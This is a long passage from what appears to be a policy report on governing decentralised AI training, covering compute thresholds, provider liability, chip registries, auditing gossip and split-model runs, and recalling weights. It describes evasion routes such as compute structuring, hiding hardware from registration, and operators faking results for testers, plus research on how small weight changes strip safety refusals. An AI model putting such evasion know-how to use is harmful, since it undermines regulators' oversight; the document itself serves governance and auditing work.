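Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights", but this was not true of the operator, Pluralis, which had nodes in every stage, did all the averaging and saved checkpoints every 500 steps. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, a new contributor downloads only its assigned stage from cloud storage. Together, however, the stored stages make up the whole model. The same was probably true of Node0-7.5B, since Snewin describes saving all its stages at matching times, partly so that the developers could evaluate the model with conventional software.

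Unextractable Protocol Models aims for the strongest claim, that no complete copy of the model ever exists in one place. The method depends on each participant controlling only a small part of the compute. Anyone who ran nodes in every stage, or held a checkpoint of all stages from the same moment, would still have parts that fit together. In a run organised like Pluralis-8B, the method would therefore keep the model from contributors but not from Pluralis. The claim would also have to hold after training, so users could run the model only through the network.

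| System | No contributor holds everything | The operator does not either | No complete copy exists in one place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | True of each node | Probably false | Probably false |
| Pluralis-8B | True | False | False |
| Pluralis-13B | True by design | Probably false | Probably false |
| Orion-100B | Apparently no outside contributors | Apparently false | Not claimed |
| SPES | False | False | False |
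| Unextractable Protocol Models | True if each contributor has little of the compute | True only if the operator also has little of it and keeps no full checkpoint | True only if both conditions hold |

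## Compute thresholds, responsible parties and unregistered hardware

Several laws impose duties on a developer once training a model has taken more than a set number of floating-point operations. Removing the aggregator or splitting the model does not change that threshold, but it can make it harder to determine who owes the duties and where the machines are.

### Counting the operations

The usual estimate for a language model is

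C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. In the forward pass, each weight multiplies a number and the result goes into a sum, which makes two operations per token. The backward pass computes one gradient for the weight and another for its input, and each takes a further multiplication and addition. That makes six in all. For a mixture-of-experts model, P includes only the weights that are active for a given token.

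If N nodes split the D tokens of a full-copy run equally, each puts D/N tokens through all P weights and performs 6PD/N operations, for a total of 6PD. In a split-model run with S equal stages, every token passes through every stage, but each stage has only P/S weights, so the total is again 6PD. The total doesn't depend on how the nodes are connected. Averaging adds very little, because when two nodes average their models, each performs one addition and one halving per weight. That is 2P operations, a third of the number needed to train on a single token.

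Decentralised training affects the model quality a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Epoch AI extrapolated that DiLoCo-style training across 10,000 nodes would need about six times the computation of a centralised run to match its quality. On that estimate, 10²⁵ FLOP spread over 10,000 nodes would produce a model about as good as one trained with 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single data centre. A compute threshold designed for data centres is therefore somewhat stricter for decentralised runs.

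Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so its total is

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

The table compares this with thresholds in current law and in a proposed treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans.

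| Threshold in FLOP | What happens above it | Covenant-72B's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Proposed treaty: the run needs approval and monitoring | 48 times the threshold |
| 10²³ | EU: the model normally counts as general-purpose | 4.8 times the threshold |
| 10²⁴ | Proposed treaty: the run is illegal | 48% of the threshold |
| 10²⁵ | EU: the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | 4.8% |
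| 10²⁶ | California and New York: the model counts as a frontier model | 0.48% |

The trillion-weight model planned as Covenant-72B's successor could get much closer to the higher thresholds. If all its weights were active for every token, the training run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 1.7 trillion tokens. If it also used as many tokens per weight as Covenant-72B, it would reach about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

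### The law in December 2026

Under the EU's AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk, if its training used a total of more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page still has this threshold. The Commission can change the threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. A provider whose model exceeds it can argue that the model is not among the most advanced.

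A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission has had powers to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, request their recall and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

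Lighter duties apply at a lower compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that generates language normally counts as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, and Covenant-72B is well above that. A provider that placed it on the EU market would need at least a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Other duties, such as keeping technical documentation for regulators, do not apply to free and open-source models below the systemic-risk level. A network that kept its weights secret and charged for access would not qualify for this exemption.

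Keeping the weights inside a network does not take a model outside the Act either, because offering access through an online interface counts as placing it on the market. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that even a model its developer never releases may be covered. The Commission gives the example of a model for internal use that is essential to a service the company provides to others.

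California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which volunteer projects are unlikely to have. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

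### What counts towards the total

Suppose that 16 replicas in a gossip run each use 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer might argue that these are 16 separate models, each far below the EU threshold. The Commission's guidelines rule this out, because when a developer creates a model by averaging weights, the computation behind all of those weights counts. The total here is 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The Commission may have been thinking of people who merge finished models, but the wording fits gossip too. The rule would apply even if nobody computed a final average, because each replica in a well-mixed run already contains contributions from all the others.

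It is less clear whether rejected updates count. A provider can leave out purely diagnostic computation, such as model testing, but must include computation used to generate private training data, even data it later discarded. In an average round of Covenant-72B's training, 24.4 peers submitted updates and 16.9 of these went into the model. If rejected updates are treated like discarded data, and if the 1.1 trillion tokens do not already include them, the total rises by 44% to about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This increase exceeds the 30% error the Commission allows in an estimate.

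Providers may instead calculate the total from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the hours they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours on H100 chips at half their peak speed comes to 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If the number of chips changes, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. This would be laborious for a run like Pluralis-8B, which had hundreds of arrivals and departures. Calculating the total from the number of tokens is simpler if someone has an honest count of them.

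### Who is responsible when nobody aggregates

The AI Act defines a provider as a person, company, public authority or other body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This definition does not depend on who computes the average. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model developed by a consortium is usually the coordinator, but it may be the consortium itself. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission stresses that each case needs its own assessment.

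In the public runs so far, the organiser is easy to identify. Covenant AI, Prime Intellect and Pluralis each organised a run, named the model and announced it. Using gossip would not have changed this, because gossip removes the aggregator, not the organiser. The responsible party is harder to identify when a blockchain program coordinates the run, as in Psyche. A program cannot be a provider, so a regulator would have to look for whoever deployed it or can change it.

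The person who starts a run is another candidate. An initiator normally chooses the architecture and a learning-rate schedule, and so knows P and the planned D before anyone else joins, which is enough to estimate total compute without knowing who will contribute. The Commission expects providers to make such an estimate before a large run begins and to notify it if they foresee passing 10²⁵ FLOP. But an initiator who then leaves the run may never place the model on the market, and in that case would not meet the EU definition of a provider.

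SB 53 fits initiators better, since it covers anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. But that person must also have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. This wording lets an initiator who relied on strangers' machines argue that the strangers used the computing power and that none of them used enough. A court might well reject this argument, because the initiator intended the whole run to take place.

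Software authors have the weakest connection to the model. Gensyn published the NoLoCo method, for example, and anyone could use it to train a model without telling Gensyn. Publishing a training method is not the same as developing a model, and in the Commission's examples, even a website that hosts a finished model is not its provider. Authors who also ran the machines through which new nodes join would have a stronger connection, because they would be doing some of the coordinating.

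Contributors supply only part of the computation and usually have no role in releasing the model. In a full-copy gossip run, however, each contributor ends up with a working replica. The first to release one commercially under their own name could meet the EU definition, and the entire run's computation would count. Someone who had run one node in a thousand might then owe the same duties as a large AI company. A contributor who held only one stage of a split model could not end up in this position.

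If no individual fits, the group as a whole might be the provider, because the definition includes any "other body". The Commission would still need someone to deal with. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, if a provider has no legal personality, the people authorised by law or by its statutes to represent it must give the Commission access to the model. A group of strangers who met through software has no statutes and probably no authorised representatives.

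A company that later adapts the model normally becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, which for Covenant-72B would be about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the Commission uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The guidelines give no example of a model whose original provider nobody can identify.

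### Registering clusters as well as models

All these laws depend largely on providers to report their own totals. A threshold on hardware gives an overseer something to look for even if nobody reports anything. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would set limits on training runs and also ban any cluster of AI chips faster than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

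A model threshold is a total amount of computation, while a cluster threshold is a speed. Sixteen H100s perform at most 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. At 40% of that speed, they would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the treaty prohibits training. The cluster rule can therefore exempt small users, as long as small clusters do not combine.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) defines chips as part of the same cluster if they are in one place, if their machines have more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition covers any gossip run, however small its nodes and with or without an aggregator, because the nodes are training one model together. Each Covenant-72B peer would have needed registration even on its own, since its eight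 B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s.

The rule may be hard to enforce. Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that developers who want to avoid regulation may be able to arrange their hardware so that it escapes registration.

This problem concerns secret runs. Runs that anyone can join have to advertise for contributors, and some keep records on a public blockchain, so a regulator can find them easily. The regulator is more likely to have trouble deciding whom to hold responsible.

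### Whether thresholds still work

Critics of compute thresholds argue that developers can hide how much compute they use. They also argue that the amount of compute has become a poor guide to what a model can do.

Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for splitting a training run into smaller jobs to stay below a limit. They argue that training methods that need little communication make this much more feasible, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it. A cloud company sees only the jobs on its own machines, so detection would depend on companies sharing information. In 2025 Kryś and colleagues judged that work on customer checks and workload monitoring was progressing too slowly.

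Hyperdimensional's autumn 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raises the same problem for rules that would make data centres identify their largest customers. If a rule applies above a set amount of compute, anyone who wants to avoid it knows how small to make each part of a training run. The essay concedes that nobody knew at the time whether a run could be split between data centres with different owners. Covenant-72B has since shown that it can, though with about 1/200 of 10²⁶ FLOP.

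Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* presents the opposing case, based on interviews with the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even if the training is spread across several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute. Long-distance training would also require fibre-optic cables on a scale that is hard to hide. The cable argument is weaker for methods like DiLoCo, which were designed for slow connections.

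Much of this disagreement depends on the size of the run. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed, and few organisations have that many. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes about 290, which far more organisations could obtain. Concentrated ownership is therefore a good reason to think that governments can monitor training at the California and New York thresholds. It is a much weaker reason at the proposed treaty's threshold, which is why the treaty relies on tracking individual chips.

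Reinforcement learning could make training harder to monitor, even at the frontier. Transformer notes that it requires less communication between chips than pretraining, so companies could spread it over smaller sites, much as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-2. The EU threshold should still cover much of this work, because the Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data.

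Kryś and colleagues also expect decentralised training to make capable models more widely available. They think this would matter most if companies that now publish their weights stopped doing so. But they do not think decentralised training makes compute less important. Low-communication methods change how developers can use chips but not how many they need, and the largest companies can adopt the same methods. They therefore still see value in export controls on chips, and suggest that governments could also look at memory and networking equipment.

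The argument that compute is a poor guide to capability depends little on where training takes place. According to Hyperdimensional, a fixed threshold covers more and more small developers as compute gets cheaper, unless lawmakers raise it. But developers also learn to do more with the same compute, so a higher threshold misses models as capable as those the original was meant to cover.

There are signs of both problems. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10²⁵ threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had asked the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. A 10²⁶ threshold may have the reverse problem. In 2024 Hyperdimensional judged that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason at length before answering, would probably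 have escaped SB 1047, a vetoed California bill built around that figure.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It argues that compute is measurable, that developers can estimate it before training and that others can verify it afterwards. Decentralised training mainly makes verification harder, since the records may be scattered over many owners. The article also recommends updating thresholds regularly, citing research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of compute every nine months. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 would achieve about as much as 10²⁶ FLOP did in mid-2024, when the EU adopted its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

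### Finding unregistered hardware

The EU, California and New York laws do not require anyone to register chips. Proposals to require registration come mostly from researchers. Scher and colleagues, who propose a treaty, acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for it.

The basic remedy is a registry of chips. New chips are easier to register because few companies make them, so governments could record each one as it leaves the factory. Scher and colleagues would find existing chips by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence and data on electricity use. MIRI expects that if governments located nearly all chips at the start, few would be left for secret runs. A registry limited to data-centre chips would have missed the consumer graphics cards used in the Node0-7.5B training run. But that run used about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the treaty's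 lowest threshold.

A registry is useful only if chips stay where their owners say they are. To check this, a server at a known place can send the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This check can reveal smuggling but not what the chip is doing, so it would not detect a registered chip that took part in a gossip run without moving.

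Scher and colleagues would therefore also monitor how chips are used, starting with whether they are training a model or only running one. They hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually do this automatically. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access.

MIRI has also added a memory limit to the treaty's definition of a cluster. A group of chips now needs registration if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if it computes more slowly than they do. Memory matters because each node in a full-copy run has to store the whole model and the optimizer state, however slowly it computes. MIRI expects the change to make secret runs more expensive and easier to detect.

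Other remedies rely on whistleblowers and financial records. The treaty offers rewards and legal protection to researchers who report illegal training. A large secret run would need many technicians to install and repair its machines, and any of them could report it. Rahman also recommends forensic accounting, which could uncover unexplained spending on chips.

Finally, the United States and China could carry out challenge inspections, either at random or at sites they found suspicious. MIRI argues that evidence from one node could lead inspectors to the rest of the network. This may work particularly well against gossip methods such as GASLoC and SPICE, in which every node needs the full list of participants to work out its next partner, so a single seized machine could identify all the others. With methods in which each node knows only a few neighbours, inspectors would have to follow the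 connections from one machine to the next.

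## Locating, auditing and recalling the trained weights

Once inspectors have found a participating machine, they can try to obtain the model, test it, check how the developers trained it and, if necessary, have it withdrawn. How much of this they can do with one machine depends mostly on whether it holds the whole model or only one stage of it.

### One copy from a full-copy run

In a full-copy run, one cooperative participant can supply the model. Any peer in Covenant-72B could have supplied it, because they all held the same weights after each round. Gossip leaves differences between replicas. Kolehmainen and colleagues found with NoLoCo that these differences shrink as the learning rate falls, so a copy from the last days of a run should be closer to the average than one from the middle.

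Auditors can estimate the disagreement, D, without knowing the average. Two replicas picked at random from n have an expected squared distance of

2D · n/(n − 1),

so even two copies give a rough figure. Averaging several copies also brings the auditors closer to the model that the developers would probably release. In a run with 16 replicas, the expected squared distance from the overall average is D for one random copy and D/5 for the average of four.

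Someone who can read the traffic may be able to get the weights without a participant's help. NoLoCo and GASLoC nodes send their complete weights to a partner, so one unencrypted exchange would reveal the whole model. Encryption would prevent this. Even without encryption, a SPICE message would reveal only about 3% of the weights.

### Whether close weights behave alike

Two replicas with nearly the same weights may still get different results in a safety test. The best evidence comes from chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, and part of it is reassuring. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) tested the effect of adding random changes of increasing size to the weights of Llama 2 7B Chat, a chatbot from Meta. Small changes left its refusals intact, and the paper calls this range of changes a "safety basin". A larger version of the model had a wider basin.

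Outside the basin, at a change of 0.25 on the paper's scale, the chatbot answered harmful requests in fluent English. Its fluency broke down only beyond 0.4, so a perplexity test at 0.25 would have shown little wrong with it.

The kind of change matters as well as its size. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports that earlier work found that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) moves a model out of the basin, while random changes within it do no harm. Replicas trained on text from one well-shuffled collection differ mostly by noise, so they are probably closer to the harmless case, though replicas trained on their owners' private data may be closer to the fine-tuned one.

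*Aligned but Fragile* (2026) reports that standard safety training can fail after small random changes to the weights, or after quantisation (storing the weights with fewer bits). An auditor who tests a model at full precision could therefore miss a problem in the quantised version that people run.

Two replicas can be equally far from the average and differ in how safely they behave, because the effect of a change also depends on which part of the model it alters. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes transplanting weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and an MLP part, which processes each token separately. On every set of malicious requests, transplanting the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as transplanting the attention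 weights. Adding more safety-trained MLP blocks sometimes made the model refuse less, so a mixture of replicas that all refuse a request might not refuse it.

These results apply only indirectly to the gossip experiments, which covered pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained has usually not been taught to refuse anything, so auditors would look for dangerous abilities instead. The experiments compared replicas' losses and next-token predictions, which do not show how much the replicas differ in such abilities.

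Auditors should therefore run the same tests on several replicas, on their average and on the checkpoint that the developers release. Testing several replicas shows how much the results vary and may expose one that somebody has altered. If a tenth of the replicas behave differently, five random picks include at least one of them 41% of the time, and 22 picks do so 90% of the time. The average needs its own test because most of the published algorithms define it as their output, although it may never have existed on any node during training.

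The released checkpoint matters most because people will use it, and developers often continue training a model before release. If it is much further from the average than the replicas are, somebody has changed it since the run. A short distance is weaker evidence that nothing important has changed, because a small change to the right weights can remove a safeguard.

### One part from every stage

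In a split-model run, auditors need a part from every stage. If they visit nodes at random, most early visits turn up something new and most later ones do not. Suppose there are 32 equally common stages and k of them are still missing. The next node has one of the missing stages with probability k/32, so finding one takes 32/k visits on average. The expected total is

32 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/32) ≈ 130.

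Finding the first 16 stages takes about 22 visits, and finding the last one takes 32. The auditors need about 206 visits for a 95% chance of a complete set. These figures assume a very large run. With only ten replicas of each stage, the average number of visits needed for a complete set falls to about 105, because the auditors never visit the same node twice.

With a list of which node holds which stage, an overseer needs only 32 visits. Pluralis-13B kept its list of nodes in a central store, so an overseer with access to that store could have skipped the random search. Without such a list, the rarest stages take the most visits to find. A stage held by 1% of the nodes takes 100 random visits on average, however common the other stages are.

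The parts also have to fit together. In ordinary training, stages copied a few minutes apart should still work as a model, although that exact model never existed during the run. It would be cleaner for every node to save its part at the same training step. Each node could also immediately publish a hash of its part, which is a short code computed from the file. It is practically impossible to find a second file with the same hash, so a node could not later hand over different weights without being caught.

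If neighbouring stages regularly change their weights together, as in Unextractable Protocol Models, the stages must be saved at the same moment. Long and colleagues tried to repair models assembled from parts saved at different times by training them further, which took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch.

They designed the method against an attacker who keeps leaving and rejoining to be assigned a new stage each time, but an overseer could use the same tactic in a run open to anyone. With three nodes, it would see all 32 stages after about 43 rounds on average. If the stages keep changing, it must hold every stage at nearly the same time. Long and colleagues put the chance of this at roughly

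(T − 2)(3pR)ˢ,

where p is the overseer's share of the nodes, R the number of replicas of each stage, S the number of stages and T the number of changes so far. For p = 1%, R = 10 and S = 32, that is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ per change. A legal order to save all the stages at once would not depend on luck, but it would have to reach at least one holder of every stage, possibly in several countries.

### Testing the model from outside

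An overseer who cannot assemble the model can still send it requests, like any other user. This is enough to measure how often it refuses harmful requests, how well it answers dangerous technical questions and whether its answers change from month to month.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at RAND, a US research institute, lists three limits of this kind of testing. First, it does not reveal uses closed to the public, such as a large disinformation operation. Second, a dishonest operator might recognise the tester from the prompts or the internet address and fake the results, though Baker and colleagues think this may be difficult. Third, the answers do not show why a model behaves as it does. If it helps with an attack, for example, the tester cannot tell whether somebody removed its safeguards or they were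 too weak from the start.

Auditors who can only test a model from outside also cannot fine-tune it to find out what it could do if someone trained it further. This limit matters less if nobody can extract the weights, because anyone who wanted to train the model further would also need the network's cooperation. In a full-copy run, any participant could fine-tune the model without that cooperation.

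Cryptography could help with the second limit. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such a proof can show that an answer came from a model whose weights the developer has committed to, for example by publishing a hash. Another kind can show that a committed checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose, and the computation it requires does not depend on how long the training took.

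*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) estimates that these proofs take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original work. In the examples it cites, proving one pass through a model with 125 million weights took over a minute, and proving one training step took about 15 minutes. For a split model, the stages would also have to commit to their weights jointly, since no single node could commit to all of them.

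### What one node's messages reveal

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (2024) shows that decentralised training only partly deserves its reputation for privacy, which rests on the data never leaving their owners. In many of the networks it studied, a single node could reconstruct the data of a large number of others, including some many steps away.

A node can work out the values of nodes it has never contacted, because every gossip message combines values by a known rule. Suppose nodes A, B and C hold 8, 0 and 10. A and B average, so both now hold 4. B then averages with C, and both hold 7. When B contacts A again, it sends 7. If A knows that B averaged only with C in the meantime, it can calculate that C held 2 × 7 − 4 = 10, although A and C never exchanged a message. In a larger network, a node collects many such equations and solves them together. To do this, it needs to know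 which nodes averaged with each other, which it could learn from the shared schedules of GASLoC and SPICE.

In training, the mixtures contain gradients, so the attack has a second step. Once the attacker has separated out one node's gradient, it can use known methods to reconstruct the examples behind it. *FedBGS* (2026) distinguishes this reconstruction from membership inference, which tries only to determine whether a particular example was in the training set. Both are probably much harder with the weights that nodes exchange in the language-model runs described earlier. NoLoCo nodes, for instance, take 50 steps on large batches between exchanges, so no exchange isolates the effect of one passage.

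Overseers could use such methods too. Membership inference might show that a node had trained on a prohibited data set, even if its owner refused to cooperate. But the same analysis could expose medical records or private messages, so an authority that recorded a run's traffic would hold sensitive data.

The usual defence is differential privacy, in which a node limits the size of each gradient and adds random noise, so that no single example has a noticeable effect. FedBGS applies it to gossip. *Privacy Preserving Gossip Learning* (Bayram, Belabbas and Başar, 2026) combines it with a private form of push-sum and chooses the updates to withstand the worst effects of the noise. Noise added to protect a patient's record would also hide a prohibited document from an auditor.

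Splitting the model does not keep the text private either. In Agora, a node needs the text itself to rebuild the compressed activations, so it can read every passage it helps process.

### Checking how the weights were made

Tests show what a model does now. To learn how much computation and what data went into it, an overseer needs training records and a way to tell whether they are genuine.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes collecting evidence on the chips themselves. At random moments, a chip would save the weights in its memory and log a hash of them. The developer would keep a training transcript with the settings, the data and regular checkpoints. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read their logs and ask for the transcript of the training run that produced those weights.

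A chip usually holds only a fragment of the model, and Shavit notes that the fragment is useless to an inspector on its own. But it is so unlikely to arise from any other run that it can identify the run that produced it. A developer who handed over a false transcript would have to find one that produced exactly the same fragment.

If a run uses a share q of an owner's chips, and each of those chips has logged useful evidence with probability r, then s inspections catch the run with probability

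1 − (1 − qr)ˢ.

Shavit assumes that a chip saves its weights once every ten days on average, so r is about 95% after a month. About 240 inspections then give a 90% chance of catching a run that uses 1% of the chips.

Smaller runs are much harder to catch. If one company owned 100,000 H100s, Shavit's method would need about 60 inspections a year to catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a month of its end, but about 16,000 a year for a run the size of Covenant-72B.

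If several owners contribute to one run, each uses only a small share of its own chips. Shavit therefore proposes treating all the chips in the world as one stock. With ten million chips three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, somewhat fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The proposal deliberately excludes gaming cards like those used for Node0-7.5B.

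Inspectors can check a transcript without repeating the entire run by using proof-of-learning, which *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes step by step. The developer stores a series of checkpoints, with the optimizer state and a list of the data used between them. The inspector picks some intervals, repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and rejects the record if the results differ too much. Some tolerance is necessary because rounding on different hardware gives slightly different weights, but researchers have found ways to exploit this tolerance.

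*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds two safeguards. The developer commits to the random training seed in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient one afterwards. The inspector also checks that each checkpoint does unusually well on the text the model has just seen, because models briefly overfit to recent data. These checks caught every known attack on proof-of-learning. In a gossip run, the inspector would probably have to use checkpoints from just before an exchange, since averaging with a partner weakens a node's overfitting to its own text.

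Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, object that overfitting to the declared data does not rule out extra, undeclared data. Their software instead records every training step in a signed chain of hashes, where each entry depends on the one before, and repeats a random selection of steps. If it repeats 1% of them and the developer faked 300, there is about a 5% chance that it repeats none of the faked steps. In a test on a model with two billion weights, training took at most 19% longer. The practical version is less well founded than the proofs, because it assumes that the developer cannot forge or modify disguised software running on the developer's own machines.

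Each of these methods requires one party to account for the whole training record. A gossip run has no such party unless an organiser collects the records, because each node's weights depend on models it received from other nodes, which in turn depend on models from others. The record can still be checked in pieces. Between two exchanges a node works alone, so an inspector could repeat that interval using only the node's starting weights and its own text. Checking an exchange requires only the models that went into it. If partners signed hashes of everything they sent, inspectors could follow the record from node to node. However, every participant would have to keep its checkpoints, and those who leave may delete theirs.

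Verde, from the company that developed NoLoCo, relies less on a trusted record-keeper. A client gives the same job to two or more trainers and compares the results. If they differ, a referee finds where the trainers disagree without repeating the job. Suppose the job has 8,000 steps. Each trainer sends hashes of 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the first mismatch narrows the dispute to 400 steps. The trainers repeat those 400 steps and send 20 more hashes, which narrows it to 20 steps, and a third round finds the step where they first differ. Each trainer repeats less than 6% of its work.

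The referee then compares hashes of the operations within that step and recomputes only the first operation whose hashes differ. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The referee always accepts the right result if at least one trainer is honest, but accepts a wrong one if all are dishonest.

Trainers must get bit-for-bit identical results when they do the same work honestly, or the referee would have to handle false disputes. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote software that fixes the order. It made training a model with a billion weights take 67% longer on a data-centre GPU. Two trainers also do the same work, so the total GPU time is more than three times that of ordinary training. In early 2025 the software supported only one GPU per trainer, which is too few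 for a node that holds a large model.

For split models, *SENTINEL* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation. It compares the activations and gradients passed between stages with a running average of earlier ones, and temporarily replaces anything suspicious with that average. The run needs no duplicate workers, so it is twice as fast as an earlier method that assigned one to every volunteer. However, the developers have to start the run in a controlled environment and keep at least one complete, reliable pipeline. The check protects the training from sabotage by volunteers, but it does not protect an outside auditor from the developers.

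Baker and colleagues divide the problem of verifying an agreement between governments into four claims to check: that developers trained and used their models as declared, that those models have the required properties, that known data centres do nothing undeclared, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Each claim needs good evidence, because a cheater needs to get around only the weakest check.

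Baker and colleagues propose six independent sources of evidence. Three are technical, namely security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence services. The technical sources need years of development, and chip security has a poor record. They mention a graduate student who broke one of Intel's certified security modules with a laptop.

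Their approach suits Google's training across four regions better than a run by volunteers. It covers thousands of high-end chips used for months, and counts scattered chips as one cluster only if a single entity controls them. If a thousand strangers contributed eight chips each, the 8,000 chips would arguably not count as a cluster. Still, the fourth claim mentions decentralised collections of chips, so they clearly had such cases in mind. It would be hard to find someone to make the declarations for a volunteer run. A government could make them for all the participants in its own territory, but a run that crossed borders would need several governments to combine their records. Chips that signed certificates of their own work would help most, because each certificate would be valid whoever owned the chip.

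| Method | What it can establish | Does it need one accountable developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Shavit's logs and transcripts | Which run a chip worked on, and how that run proceeded | Yes, to supply the full transcript |
| Choi and colleagues' data checks | Which text produced the weights | Yes |
| Liu and Sharma's signed chain | That the recorded steps took place, with no undeclared ones | Yes |
| Verde | Which trainer computed a disputed step wrongly | No, but someone has to specify the job |
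| SENTINEL | Whether volunteers are sending false signals between stages | It needs an operator with a reliable pipeline |
| Baker and colleagues' six sources | Whether all large-scale computing follows the rules | It needs a company or government to answer for the chips |

### Stopping a run and recalling the model

An authority can stop a training run by disconnecting enough machines. Recalling the weights is harder, because the machines may still have them on their disks.

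In a full-copy run, a single surviving copy preserves the model. Suppose 1,000 participants each have a 99% chance of deleting their copy when told to. On average ten copies survive, and the chance that none survives is about 0.004%. Anyone with a surviving copy could distribute it again within hours or days. Shavit points out that people can copy finished weights without being detected, so he proposes preventing the training of dangerous models instead of tracking them down afterwards. A recall could still remove the model from large cloud services and download sites, which would keep many people from using it.

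In a split-model run, the model stops working once every replica of any one stage has gone. If an authority removes a share q of the nodes at random, and each of S stages has R replicas, the chance of this is

1 − (1 − qᴿ)ˢ.

For 32 stages with ten replicas each, it rises steeply.

| Share of nodes removed at random | Chance of losing at least one stage |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 70% | 60% |
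| 80% | 97% |

Removing nodes at random is inefficient. An authority that knew which ten nodes held a particular stage could stop the model by removing only those ten, which make up 3% of the total. In Pluralis-8B, switching off the eight nodes that held the first stage, all of which belonged to Pluralis, would have been enough.

The network may still recover. A disconnected node can reconnect, a stored checkpoint can replace a missing stage, and participants could train a new stage to fit the remaining 31, probably at much less than the cost of the original run. Unextractable Protocol Models would make recovery harder, because an older backup of a stage would no longer fit its neighbours. This method, designed to protect the network's revenue, could therefore also help a regulator who seized all the current replicas.

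### The no-off problem

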